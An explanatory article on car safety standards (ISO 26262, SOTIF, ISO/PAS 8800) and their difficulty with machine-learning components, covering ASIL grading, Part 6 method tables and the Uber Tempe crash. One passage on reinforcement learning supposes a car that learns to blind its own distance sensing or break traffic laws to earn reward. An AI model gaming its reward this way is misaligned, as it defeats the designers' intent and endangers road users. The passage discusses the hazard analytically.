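# Car safety standards for machine learning (ISO 26262, SOTIF and ISO/PAS 8800) and what they offer general-purpose AI

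## How ISO 26262 made vehicle electronics safe before machine learning

ISO 26262 is an international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles. Functional safety means the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems, such as an airbag that fires without a crash or a brake controller that stops responding to the pedal. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the first edition in 2011 and the second in 2018. The second is still the baseline for production vehicles, according to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026). A newer standard, ISO 21448, usually called SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality), covers systems that behave dangerously without malfunctioning. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts both standards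 to components that use artificial intelligence.

All three standards grew out of the same engineering practice, in which a team writes down what the machine must do, traces each safety requirement to the part that has to meet it, and checks the part against its description. Machine learning makes this difficult because nobody writes down the behaviour of a trained component. Developers of general-purpose AI (models, such as large language models, built for many uses rather than one specified task) have the same problem, so the car industry's attempts to solve it are relevant to them too. Those attempts are hard to understand without knowing the methods that came before them.

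### Who writes these documents

ISO is a federation of national standards bodies. Companies, test houses and public authorities send experts to its technical committees, which negotiate a draft that most of the field can accept. At least 75% of the member bodies that vote must then approve the draft, according to the front matter of Part 6 of ISO 26262, which covers software (ISO, 2011). A consensus standard written under this rule develops slowly and tends to settle on methods that many firms already know.

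ISO's Technical Committee 22 covers road vehicles. In 2015 it reorganised into eleven subcommittees, partly because its old structure had not kept up with electronics and software, according to JSAE, the Japanese society of automotive engineers. Subcommittee 32 (ISO/TC 22/SC 32), which has a Japanese chair and secretariat, is now responsible for ISO 26262. It also covers wiring harnesses, trailer connectors, cybersecurity and software updates, according to *ISO/TC 22/SC 32*, a page from the German standards body DIN.

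The committee's publications can differ in authority. An International Standard has gone through the full vote. ISO describes a Technical Specification as a document for subjects still under technical development, or for cases where experts cannot yet agree on a standard; users try it and send comments. Committees review a Technical Specification every three years and an International Standard every five, according to *About ISO Documents*, a guide from ISO/TC 204, the committee for intelligent transport systems. A Publicly Available Specification, or PAS, meets an urgent market need. It requires only the consensus of a working group or an outside organisation, and within six years ISO must turn it into an International Standard or withdraw it. SOTIF began as a PAS in 2019 and became a standard in 2022. ISO/PAS 8800 is still a PAS, so its six years run out at the end of 2030.

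ISO 26262 has been a full standard from the start. It is the automotive version of IEC 61508, a cross-industry standard for safety-related electronics. The ten parts of the 2011 edition applied to passenger cars of up to 3,500 kg. The 2018 edition covers all series-production road vehicles except mopeds (ISO 2018, Part 6). Its listed changes include guidance for semiconductors and requirements for motorcycles (ISO 2018, Part 1). ISO confirmed Part 6 in 2024 and now lists it as "to be revised".

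Both editions of the standard cover hazards caused by malfunctions but leave out nominal performance, which is how well a system does its job when it works as designed. For example, a cruise control that brakes weakly because its designers chose weak braking is outside the scope. This exclusion was sensible for the electronics of 2011 because other standards already dealt with the performance of brakes and cruise controls.

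### From a hazard to a grade

Engineers first define the "item", the system or group of systems that performs a function for the whole vehicle, such as braking. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) explains that this definition marks where the standard applies. Engineers then carry out a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), in which they list hazardous events and grade them.

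Analysts look for malfunctions by applying a set of guide words to each function. Abbaspour, Arab and Mousavi (2024), in *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety Analysis with Generative AI*, list "no", "unintended", "early", "late", "more", "less", "inverted" and "intermittent". Applied to braking, these yield malfunctions such as no braking, late braking, too little braking and unrequested braking. A malfunction becomes a hazardous event only in combination with a driving situation, such as a loss of braking at 90 km/h in dense traffic, so the analysts also need a list of situations. Becker, Arthur and Brewer (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System*, a study for the US road-safety agency, combined speed, road surface, road shape, manoeuvre, traffic and pedestrians into 201 situations for one ordinary braking system.

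Each hazardous event then gets three grades. Severity, from S0 to S3, is the harm to people if the crash happens, and S3 means death or injuries that the victim may well not survive. Exposure, from E0 to E4, is how often vehicles are in the situation. It excludes the probability of the fault itself, because the grades are used to decide how hard engineers must work to reduce that probability. Controllability, from C0 to C3, is the ability of the people involved to avoid the harm in time. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) bases it on an average driver who has normal training and is fit to drive. Becker and colleagues add that the ability of passengers and people near the vehicle to avoid harm can also count, such as a pedestrian's chance of jumping clear.

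A lookup table turns the three grades into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, which sets how much rigour the standard demands. Events below A get the label QM, for quality management, meaning that ordinary good practice is enough. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* reduces the table's 36 cells to a sum of the three grades.

| S + E + C | Result | Combinations (of 36) |
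|---|---|---|
| 10 | ASIL D | 1 |
| 9 | ASIL C | 3 |
| 8 | ASIL B | 6 |
| 7 | ASIL A | 8 |
| 6 or less | QM | 18 |

If any of the three grades is zero, the event gets no ASIL. The rule reproduces every cell of the table as Becker and colleagues print it. An event gets D only if it has the worst grade on all three scales. Each step down from there, on any scale, lowers the level by one, so a fatal hazard can end up at A or even QM if the situation is rare enough or the driver can cope. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) gives the loss of both rear lights as an example of A, the loss of brake lights as B, some kinds of unwanted braking or acceleration as C, and an airbag that goes off without cause as D.

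### Grading a missed pedestrian

In a car with automatic emergency braking, a camera monitors the road, and the car brakes by itself if a pedestrian is in the way and the driver does not react. Suppose this function fails silently while the car is travelling at 50 km/h in town.

Severity is easy to rate. In *A Simulation-Based Methodology for Aiding Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Hazard Analysis*, Sini and Violante (2020) simulated the loss of emergency braking behind another car and put every crash with a speed difference of 36 km/h or more in S3. A pedestrian is even more vulnerable, with no bodywork for protection. Becker and colleagues rate exposure as E4 when a situation may well fill more than 10% of driving time, as driving past pedestrians in town plausibly does.

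The remaining factor, controllability, depends on how much time the driver has. Sini and Violante graded it by time to collision, the number of seconds until impact if nobody changes speed. They assigned C1 to 4 seconds or more, C2 to between 3 and 4 seconds, and C3 to less than 3. They chose these thresholds for one car following another, so applying them to a pedestrian is only an illustration. At 50 km/h, a car covers 13.9 metres a second.

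| Distance when the pedestrian steps out | Time to collision | Grades | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 4.3 s | S3, E4, C1 | 8 | ASIL B |
| 50 m | 3.6 s | S3, E4, C2 | 9 | ASIL C |
| 25 m | 1.8 s | S3, E4, C3 | 10 | ASIL D |

Under the standard, analysts must give a hazard the highest grade it receives in any situation, so this one is graded D. On a country road, where there are fewer pedestrians, an analyst might justify an exposure rating of E3, which would lower each row by one level.

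Published analyses of emergency braking reach different ASILs. Abbaspour and colleagues, who had a generative model draft the analysis and a safety engineer correct it, assigned D to a failure to brake for pedestrians and other road users. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, rated the severity of a missed pedestrian as very high but controllability as high too, since the driver can still brake. High controllability suggests C1, which limits the rating to B. Sini and Violante ran twelve car-to-car tests and got seven Bs, one A, three QMs and one D. In the test rated D, the car in front braked hard from only 12 metres away, leaving one second to react. They attributed that case to misuse by a driver who was following too closely, and assigned B to the safety goal. Under a worst-case rule, that decision is open to challenge.

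The ASIL letters vary because analysts make different assumptions about the driver. If emergency braking is a backup for someone who is watching the road, losing it leaves that person in the same position as someone driving an older car without it. If drivers have come to rely on it, losing it is much worse. Both assumptions are plausible. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* applies the same reasoning to automation: as human drivers become less available to step in, some systems move to higher ASILs.

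The lookup is mechanical, but the grades that go into it are a matter of judgement. Becker's analysts never reached consensus on how controllable unintended acceleration is. *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2023), from the engineering society SAE International, gives a method and worked results meant to narrow such differences for motion-control systems. The most recent evidence is *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which collects 3,000 cases of unintended drive force or torque from industrial projects. Two engineers reviewed each case and agreed on about 90% of the annotations, and a senior colleague settled the rest. That level of agreement is respectable, although the two had trained together on the edge cases beforehand. Nine language models, including GPT-5.5, did far worse on the same material. Their best score for the ASIL was 0.261 out of 1, with all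 levels weighted equally, and misjudged controllability was a main cause of the low scores.

### Requirements, the V model and the method tables

For every hazardous event rated above QM, engineers write a safety goal, a top-level requirement that the item must meet. In this example, the goal might be that the car brakes when it is on a collision course with a pedestrian. The goal carries the highest ASIL among the hazards it covers and a limit on how long a fault may last before it becomes dangerous. Engineers then break the goal into requirements for the camera, the control unit, the software and the brakes, and each requirement inherits the goal's ASIL (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017, *An Analysis of ISO 26262*). Becker and colleagues derived 198 requirements from eight safety goals for a braking system with no trained components.

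Development follows the V model, which is much older than the standard. On the left arm of the V, developers work from the general to the particular. For software, they specify the safety requirements, design the architecture, then design and write the individual units. On the right arm, they test the units first, then the units joined together, and finally the whole software against its safety requirements. Each test checks the work against the description at the same height on the left arm. Hardware has a similar V, and both fit inside a larger V for the whole system. An assessor can therefore trace any line of code through its unit, the architecture and the requirements to the hazard it helps prevent. This requires a complete left arm, but a trained component lacks some of the descriptions that belong there.

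At each step the ASIL decides which methods the developers should use. Part 6 sets this out in tables. Salay and colleagues counted 75 software techniques in them, 34 of which concern single units, and they range from testing at boundary values to a ban on using one variable name for several things. The table for handling errors in the software architecture, as they reproduce it, looks like this:

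| Mechanism | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a Static recovery mechanism | + | + | + | + |
| 1b Graceful degradation | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| 1c Independent parallel redundancy | o | o | + | ++ |
| 1d Correcting codes for data | + | + | + | + |

Two plus signs mean "highly recommended", one means "recommended", and "o" means that the committee took no position for or against. Static recovery brings the software back to a usable state after an error, for instance by repeating a step. Graceful degradation drops less important functions to keep the vital ones running. Independent parallel redundancy computes the same result by two or more separate routes, so that a mistake in one shows up as a disagreement. Correcting codes repair garbled data. The cheap mechanisms are recommended at every level, while redundancy, which is expensive, goes from "o" at A and B to highly recommended at D.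 In the pedestrian example, the analysts who arrived at D therefore have to think seriously about building the function twice, while those who arrived at B do not.

Salay and colleagues write that an item at ASIL D would "require" the redundancy, which is slightly stronger than the standard's rules for reading its tables allow. Developers must apply all entries numbered 1, 2, 3 as recommended. For entries marked 1a, 1b, 1c, they choose a suitable combination, should prefer the more highly recommended methods, and must justify the choice. They may also use an unlisted method if they justify it. More generally, they may depart from a requirement if they have a rationale that someone has assessed. In principle, developers could therefore always argue for an unlisted technology, including machine learning, but they had no accepted way to make the argument.

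### Random faults and systematic faults

The standard treats two kinds of failure in a vehicle's electronics separately. One is random hardware failure, in which a part wears out or breaks, as when a solder joint cracks or a memory cell flips. Nobody can predict when a given chip will fail, but across a million chips the rate is fairly steady, so engineers can calculate with it. They measure it in FIT (failures in time), where one FIT is one failure in a billion hours of operation. *What Is Automotive Functional Safety?*, from the large car-parts supplier Aptiv, lists the FIT rate among the requirements that come with a safety goal. If a million cars each have a part rated at 100 FIT and run 400 hours a year, the fleet accumulates 400 million hours and about 40 of the parts fail annually. Part 5 of the standard, on hardware, has one clause for evaluating the architecture with metrics and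 another for estimating how often random failures would violate a safety goal. The 2018 edition updated the target values for the metrics.

A systematic fault is a mistake built into a product, such as a wrong requirement, a design error or a bug. It is present in every copy from the start and has an effect whenever certain conditions occur. Software does not wear out, so all its faults are systematic. Part 6 therefore covers requirements, design and testing, not failure rates. It addresses faults through a disciplined development process that is stricter at higher levels and includes the V model, method tables, reviews, and an explicit link from every requirement to its test.

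This approach assumes that a careful process leaves few serious bugs. That is reasonable for code that a competent colleague can read line by line, and no one has a better approach for ordinary software. The standard defines unreasonable risk as risk that people judge "unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts". As Becker and colleagues explain, a team that follows the standard has reduced the remaining risk to a level the industry accepts, but has not measured it or shown that it is zero.

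### A camera that learned to see pedestrians

The emergency brake in the example needs a part that can tell a pedestrian from a traffic cone in a camera image, and developers build that part with machine learning. Salay and colleagues distinguish programmed components, which people write in a programming language, from machine-learning components, which are trained models. For images, the model is usually a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. The network takes in pixel values and outputs boxes around supposed pedestrians, each with a confidence score.

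At first the weights are arbitrary, so the boxes land anywhere. The developers then run the network on a training set, a large collection of images with every pedestrian already marked. After each batch of images, an algorithm shifts the weights slightly to bring the network's boxes closer to the marked ones. After many rounds the network finds most pedestrians, even in images outside the training set. The developers never write rules about features such as legs or coats, and no one can read such rules off the weights.

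A network may do well on its training images because it has fitted their accidental details, which is called overfitting. Developers therefore measure the error rate on a separate test set that was not used in training. If the test set contains 1,000 pedestrians and the network misses 70, the miss rate is 7%. Chance alone could move this figure by about 1.5 percentage points in either direction. The figure also applies only to pedestrians who resemble those in the test set, and Salay and colleagues point out that the actual rate on the road may differ even from a perfect estimate.

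Borg and colleagues developed such a detector openly, which makes it a convenient example for discussing the later standards. Their system, SMIRK, brakes for pedestrians on country roads and exists only in a simulator. A radar detects an object ahead and calculates the time to collision. If that is under 4 seconds, a neural network decides from the camera image whether the object is a pedestrian, while a second mechanism rejects images that look unlike the training data. The car brakes at full force if the network identifies a pedestrian and the image is not rejected. The team used one set of images for development, another for internal tests, and a third for verification, which had no influence on the training.

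SMIRK's top safety requirement is that it brakes if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Missing a pedestrian violates this requirement, and so does braking for something else, which the team calls ghost braking. Ghost braking is dangerous because the driver can do nothing to counteract it. If the developers accept bounding boxes with lower confidence, the car misses fewer pedestrians but does more ghost braking.

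The team then set numerical requirements for the detector. Within 80 metres, it must identify pedestrians with 93% accuracy and place them within 50 cm of their true position. Within 50 metres, it may miss no more than 7% of them. False alarms must stay at or below 0.1% per image. Because the camera delivers ten images a second, the team also requires that in 99% of runs of five images, no pedestrian is missed in more than one image. This is stricter than the 7% limit, since a detector that missed pedestrians in 7% of images at random would miss one at least twice in about 4% of runs, four times the 1% the team allows.

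A programmer would fix a hand-written braking routine that failed on 7% of inputs, but the detector's specification allows it to miss that many. Some of those misses will happen even when all the hardware works and the code does what its author intended. ISO 26262 was not written for this kind of hazard, which SOTIF later addressed.

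## Why trained components did not fit ISO 26262, 2012 to 2018

Engineers at Bosch and the testing company TÜV SÜD described hazards of this kind in 2012, the year after the first edition of ISO 26262 came out. *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems*, by Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues, compared older functions such as anti-lock brakes with newer ones that monitor traffic. Anti-lock brakes depend on the physics of the car, which engineers can describe completely enough to derive a full specification. An automatic emergency brake has to estimate where other vehicles are, interpret the scene and predict what other drivers will do. This requires assumptions, some of which will be false in some situations. Spanfelner and colleagues did not expect better sensors or faster computers to change this.

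### A gap in the V model

Their example of a false assumption came from a 2009 German court case. The designers of an airbag had defined a crash as acceleration above a certain value in a certain direction. When a car hit a pothole, the jolt exceeded that value, the airbag fired, and an accident followed. The airbag worked as specified. The mistake was in defining a crash by acceleration, and no test against the specification could have caught it.

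Airbag designers know in advance where their simplification is weak. Object recognition is harder because nobody can write down what every vehicle looks like from every angle, so developers tune a model on samples. Even thousands of hours of labelled driving cover only a small part of what can happen, and no document gives the right answers for the rest. A model's good fit to the samples is weak evidence that it will handle those other cases. Spanfelner and colleagues illustrate this with a straight line that closely fits points generated by a sine curve.

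This breaks the V model on both sides. On the left, the safety goals describe the car but the software requirements describe only a general learning method, and nothing connects the two until training. On the right, unit tests can show that the learning method works as designed, but developers could satisfy a code-coverage rule by testing every untrained neuron in a network without learning whether the network can recognise a vehicle.

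The paper proposed treating such weaknesses much as the standard already treats random hardware failures. Developers would set an acceptable rate of safety-goal violations for the whole system. They would then test it under combinations of adverse factors until they had statistical evidence that the real rate was lower, and keep monitoring after the sale. One such weakness is a radar mistaking a Coke can or a gully cover for a car. Developers could estimate how often a can lies at the angle and distance that cause the mistake, or run the finished system on a large data set and count its mistakes.

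Spanfelner and colleagues wanted the second edition of ISO 26262 to cover functional insufficiencies. They argued that a standard that excluded them would, to be consistent, also have to exclude airbags and stability control, and would become "largely useless and inapplicable". This overstates the case, because by their own account the range of ambiguous jolts is so narrow that it hardly matters for airbags in practice. Ambiguity matters more for a camera looking for obstacles.

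### New hazards, familiar failures

In 2017, Salay and colleagues at the University of Waterloo in Canada reviewed all ten parts of the 2011 edition for areas that concern software components but should treat trained ones differently. They found five: how analysts identify hazards, which faults and failure modes they consider, what a training set can replace, how much of a system may use machine learning, and which software techniques developers must use. The first belongs to Part 3, on the concept phase, and the other four to Part 6. The findings are arguments from the standard's text, not results from a certification project.

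ISO 26262 defines a hazard as a source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour. Salay and colleagues found this too narrow and recommended a definition that includes harm from the interaction between people and the vehicle, which can occur without a malfunction. For example, a driver who overestimates automated steering may stop watching the road, and after months of assistance may have lost some of the skill needed to step in.

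Salay and colleagues also considered reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. They cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and others, for the idea that a system may find ways to earn reward that its designers didn't intend. A car that loses points for driving too close to others might learn to exploit a weakness in its sensors so that it no longer registers the distance. Another might break traffic laws to arrive sooner. Salay and colleagues saw no need for a new rule, since both hazards result from a fault in the reward function and the standard already covers faults. This works as a classification but gives engineers little practical help, because someone reviewing the reward function line by line will probably not foresee the sensor exploit, which depends on what the system discovers during training.

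Salay and colleagues made a similar argument about failure modes. Under the standard, analysts list the ways each part can fail and trace the consequences. Trained components have some distinctive faults, such as a badly chosen network layout or a poor training set. But these faults all result in a wrong output for some input, as do most failures of ordinary software. They therefore concluded that the existing failure analysis would be adequate.

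A false message that the road is clear has the same effect on the brake controller whether a bug or bad training data produced it. But analysts also need to know which failures occur together, and trained components differ in this respect, because two networks that learned from the same images may miss the same pedestrians. In *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262*, Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues (2020) give an example from lane detection, in which two networks of similar design with the same training data are too alike to back each other up. They object that the Waterloo analysis did not assess how well existing techniques catch the newly identified failure modes and hazards. They also cite a catalogue of 1,470 separate hazards that could affect computer vision. With so many possible causes of a wrong output, the analysis has to do much more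 than identify the output as wrong.

### Samples in place of a specification

Salay and colleagues illustrated the specification problem with the task of recognising a pedestrian. They cited psychological research suggesting that rules capture such human categories only in part, and that examples are needed for the rest. Perception may therefore be impossible to specify completely. Banning machine learning would not help, because a programmer would face the same problem.

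The Waterloo group was more hopeful than Spanfelner and colleagues about specifying requirements above and around the network. "Identify pedestrians" is abstract, but an assessor can trace it to a hazard. Developers can also write exact requirements for the training data and check the data against them. The group therefore recommended conventional programming wherever a full specification is possible. For perception, it would accept a partial specification and rules for the coverage of the training set.

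At high ASILs, they doubted that better data alone could make the error rate low enough, because each added factor multiplies the number of possible situations. Ten factors, such as lighting, weather and clothing, with five variants each give almost ten million combinations. They also wanted the standard to require fault tolerance, for instance by using two pedestrian detectors with different models and training sets, so that a disagreement between them would reveal a possible error.

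### The advice against end-to-end learning

In 2016 Bojarski and others trained a network to steer a car directly from raw sensor data, without separate parts for finding the lane or planning a path. Salay and colleagues advised ISO not to encourage this approach, which they called end-to-end learning. ISO 26262 assumes that a system is built from components with distinct jobs, so that an assessor can understand it one component at a time. Even if researchers can find such components inside a trained network, a slightly different training set can rearrange them, so evidence about one component might be worthless after retraining. Salay and colleagues also cited a theoretical result that end-to-end learning can sometimes need exponentially more training data than a system with a programmed architecture.

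These are good reasons to think that an assessor could not apply ISO 26262 to an end-to-end system, but weaker reasons to think that the system would crash more often, because the paper compares no accident or test data and carmakers have since moved towards such systems. It is also hard to distinguish an end-to-end system from one built from components. Salay and colleagues admit that a single oversized component raises the same difficulty, and that the standard's limits on component size are hard to apply to a network whose complexity nobody can judge.

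Radlak and colleagues also leave end-to-end systems aside, but they think that waiting until the level of individual software units to consider machine learning is too late. They would involve machine-learning engineers from the concept phase onwards. Two diverse networks, for example, may each need their own graphics processor, but engineers who join only when software development begins arrive after someone else has chosen the hardware.

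### Which software techniques survive

Salay and colleagues assumed that programmers write the architecture and that machine learning is used only within individual units. This left them 34 of the 75 techniques in Part 6 to assess, which they sorted into three groups.

| Judgement | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Applies | Testing at boundary values | The tester needs only inputs and outputs |
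| Applies | Fault injection | Testers can break links in the network or change weights at random |
| Adapt | Walk-through, in which colleagues go through the code together | Nobody can follow the reasoning in the weights |
| Does not apply | No multiple use of variable names | A trained model has nothing that corresponds to it |

About 40% of the 34 techniques (13 or 14) did not apply. Radlak and colleagues read the Waterloo work a little more favourably and put the usable share of the highly recommended techniques at 70%. Both figures weight all techniques equally, although losing a rule about variable names matters less than losing the walk-through. More worryingly, the highly recommended techniques that carried over unchanged mostly belonged to the lower ASILs, so they would help least with a component such as an emergency brake rated ASIL D.

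Borg, Englund and colleagues (2018) heard a similar complaint from industry in monthly workshops with automotive experts in Sweden. In *Safely Entering the Deep*, they concluded that ISO 26262 "largely contravenes the nature of" deep neural networks, and they named source-code review and exhaustive coverage testing as examples of techniques that cannot work. They conceded that the workshops were ad hoc and hard to replicate, so these support the general complaint but not the 40% figure.

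Salay and colleagues suspected that much of the problem came from the standard's wording. The tables were written with languages such as C or Java in mind, and they also fit badly with mature alternatives such as functional and logic programming. The rule about variable names is meant to prevent confusion that could hide a bug. A standard could state that intent, require "accepted clarity increasing" techniques, and let developers choose those that suit their technology.

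### Part 6, requirement by requirement

In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (August 2018), two members of the group, Salay and Czarnecki, assessed every requirement in Part 6 of the 2011 edition of ISO 26262. They amended the requirements that fitted badly and wrote new ones to fill the gaps. They counted 83 methods, the earlier 75 plus eight coding guidelines.

They traced most of the trouble to two obstacles: the lack of a complete specification, and weights that people cannot interpret. To measure the damage, they calculated how much of the standard's recommended checking would survive each obstacle. For a given ASIL *a*, the score is

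S(a) = Σ C(m) · R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a)

where C(m) is 1 if method *m* is still usable and 0 if it is not, and R(m, a) is 2 for a highly recommended method and 1 for a recommended one. Suppose a table has two highly recommended methods and one recommended method, and only one of the highly recommended ones becomes unusable. The score is then 3/5, or 0.6. Averaged over the four ASILs, they got these results:

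| Condition | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the implementation | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| A specification, but people cannot interpret the implementation | 0.26 | 0.97 |

Verification here means checking a design or its code by review, analysis or proof. An implementation that nobody can interpret greatly limits verification but hardly affects testing, as long as there is a specification to test against. A neural network that detects pedestrians lacks both a specification and an interpretable implementation, while each row covers only one of these problems. A method that works when both are missing should also work when only one is, so the network's scores can be no higher than 0.26 for verification and 0.52 for testing.

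Their first new requirement, a decision gate, forbids developers from using machine learning for any safety requirement that programmers can implement acceptably without it. "Detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" needs a trained component, but "detect obstacles within 10 metres" may not, because conventional signal processing can find obstacles with radar or laser sensors. Detecting obstacles is enough for a car that only has to avoid collisions, since pedestrians are obstacles too, but not for a car that must choose which of two obstacles to hit.

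Where machine learning is permitted, developers write the strongest partial specification they can. It may include sufficient conditions (a standing figure with a head, a torso, two arms and two legs is almost certainly a pedestrian) and necessary conditions (a pedestrian must be less than 8 feet, or 2.44 metres, tall). It may also include invariants, which require the output to stay the same when the input changes in a specified way. For example, if F is the detector, I is an image and g shifts the image's contents one pixel to the right, then F(g(I)) = F(I) must hold for every image. Developers can use these rules to generate training data, check the finished model and monitor it on the road.

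Even simple rules about people have exceptions. The height rule would exclude a man whom Guinness World Records measured at 2.51 metres, although the 2017 paper's earlier limit of 9 feet (2.74 metres) would not. Salay and Czarnecki claim only that such conditions are very likely to hold. They also point out that "leg" and "torso" are no easier to define in pixels than "pedestrian".

For the existing requirements, they kept the purpose where the letter no longer made sense:

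| Part 6, 2011 edition | Judgement | What they proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Specify the software safety requirements | Partly applicable | A partial specification plus requirements for the data |
| Design principles, such as no recursion | Not applicable | Keep the aims of few faults and a comprehensible model |
| Structural coverage, the share of the code that tests exercise | Not directly applicable | Similar measures, such as the share of neurons that tests activate |
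| Walk-through and inspection | Applicable if people can interpret the model | Prefer the most interpretable type of model that can do the job |
| A test environment close to the real one | Applicable, and more important than before | Check for differences between the training and operating environments |

Salay and Czarnecki added requirements with no counterpart in the standard. Developers would have to show that a model relies on features with a causal link to its output. For example, the average brightness of an image might correlate with pedestrians in one data set, but a car should not brake because of it. Developers would also have to check that the model passed each test for the right reason. Both requirements depend on methods for interpreting neural networks, which Salay and Czarnecki describe as a subject of active research.

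The coverage row shows a risk in stating requirements by intent, because a substitute measure can resemble the original and still not serve its purpose. Assessors use code coverage to find the parts of a program that the tests have never run. Tests that activate every neuron in a network do not show that it has learned what a pedestrian is. Someone has to judge whether a substitute achieves the aim, and in 2018 the field had few agreed practices for doing so.

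Error rates are another gap. Under Part 6, a failed test is serious at every ASIL, because programmers can correct the code for any input they know about. Salay and Czarnecki accept that a trained component will fail some tests. They tie the maximum error rate to the safety requirement and its ASIL, but give no figure for any level. The SMIRK team's limit of 7% missed pedestrians is the kind of number they call for, but an assessor could not tell from Salay and Czarnecki's text whether 7% was low enough.

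### What the second edition changed

ISO published the second edition four months later, in December 2018. The foreword to Part 6 of ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018) lists the main changes. They include the wider range of vehicles, references to cybersecurity, and guidance on fault tolerance and model-based development, but nothing on machine learning. The table of coding topics gained an entry on concurrency (processes that run at the same time) and otherwise still covers matters such as naming conventions and style guides. The scope still excludes nominal performance, so Spanfelner and colleagues did not get what they had asked for.

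Two changes in the 2018 edition of ISO 26262 help a little when an engineer wants to replace a listed method. The objectives are more detailed, which makes it clearer what the method was for, and independent reviews and assessments now focus on those objectives. The 2011 edition already allowed unlisted methods with a rationale, as a marked-up copy of Part 2 from ISO shows. IEC 61508, the parent standard, is stricter and explicitly recommends against artificial intelligence, according to Radlak and colleagues.

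The ISO committee chose to address functional insufficiencies in a separate document, ISO/PAS 21448, *Road vehicles* (2019). It came out one month after the second edition of ISO 26262 and does not cover faults, which remain under ISO 26262. An official gap analysis did not appear until 2024, in Annex C of ISO/PAS 8800. According to ISO, the next edition of ISO 26262 was still a working draft when comments on its Part 1 closed in March 2026.

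## SOTIF and hazards without a fault, 2018 to 2022

Work on that separate document began in 2016, according to *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023), a critical study from the German Aerospace Center. On 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, although nothing in the car had broken. ISO published the document in January 2019.

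The car was a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with experimental driving software. It was travelling at about 45 mph (72 km/h) at night, with an employee in the driver's seat to step in if necessary. The victim was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's recordings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The driving software had reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

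### What the software detected in Tempe

The radar picked up the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 107 metres ahead. The car needed 2.1 seconds to stop at full braking. The software tracked her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
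| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

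The software predicted where an object would go from its class and its earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever the class changed. A woman walking steadily towards the car's lane was therefore repeatedly treated as a new object with no history. The software treated anything in the class "other" as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their current lane. It was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

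The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second after detecting an emergency, because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently. After that second, the software would brake hard only if this could still prevent the crash, not just make it less severe. It could not, so the car sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. Uber had also limited the rate at which braking could increase to 5 m/s³. At that rate, the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum braking Uber allowed, 7 m/s², which was longer than the time left. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph (63 km/h).

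Volvo's own emergency brake was off because Uber disabled it whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber did this because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other and the brake unit had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variants of the pedestrian's movement, assuming perfect sensors. The braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three.

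The employee in the driver's seat was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to react in time. About five months earlier, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one, and its supervisors rarely reviewed video from the operator-facing camera.

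NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators, the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Uber knew its software was unfinished and relied on a person to compensate, so the emphasis on supervision is understandable. But people are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails, as NTSB also noted, so the software's weaknesses were still dangerous with an operator in the car.

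### Functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions

ISO 26262 is of little help with the Tempe software, because it deals with departures from an intended function that is assumed to be safe. SOTIF deals with the safety of the function itself. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) defines SOTIF as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazardous behaviour related to functional insufficiencies. A functional insufficiency can be a flaw in the specification, such as a wrong behaviour or a missing case, or a performance insufficiency, where the technology is not capable enough for the situation.

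An insufficiency can stay harmless for years. It becomes dangerous when the car meets a triggering condition, a specific circumstance in a driving scenario that sets off a hazardous reaction. An emergency braking system might recognize large flat objects poorly, for example, and the triggering condition might be a road sign that it mistakes for a car. In Tempe the triggering condition was a person crossing mid-block with a bicycle. The main failings there can be sorted as follows.

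| What went wrong | Category |
|---|---|
| The software did not recognise a person pushing a bicycle | Performance insufficiency |
| It discarded past positions when an object's class changed | Insufficiency of specification |
| It did not expect pedestrians to cross away from a crosswalk | Insufficiency of specification |
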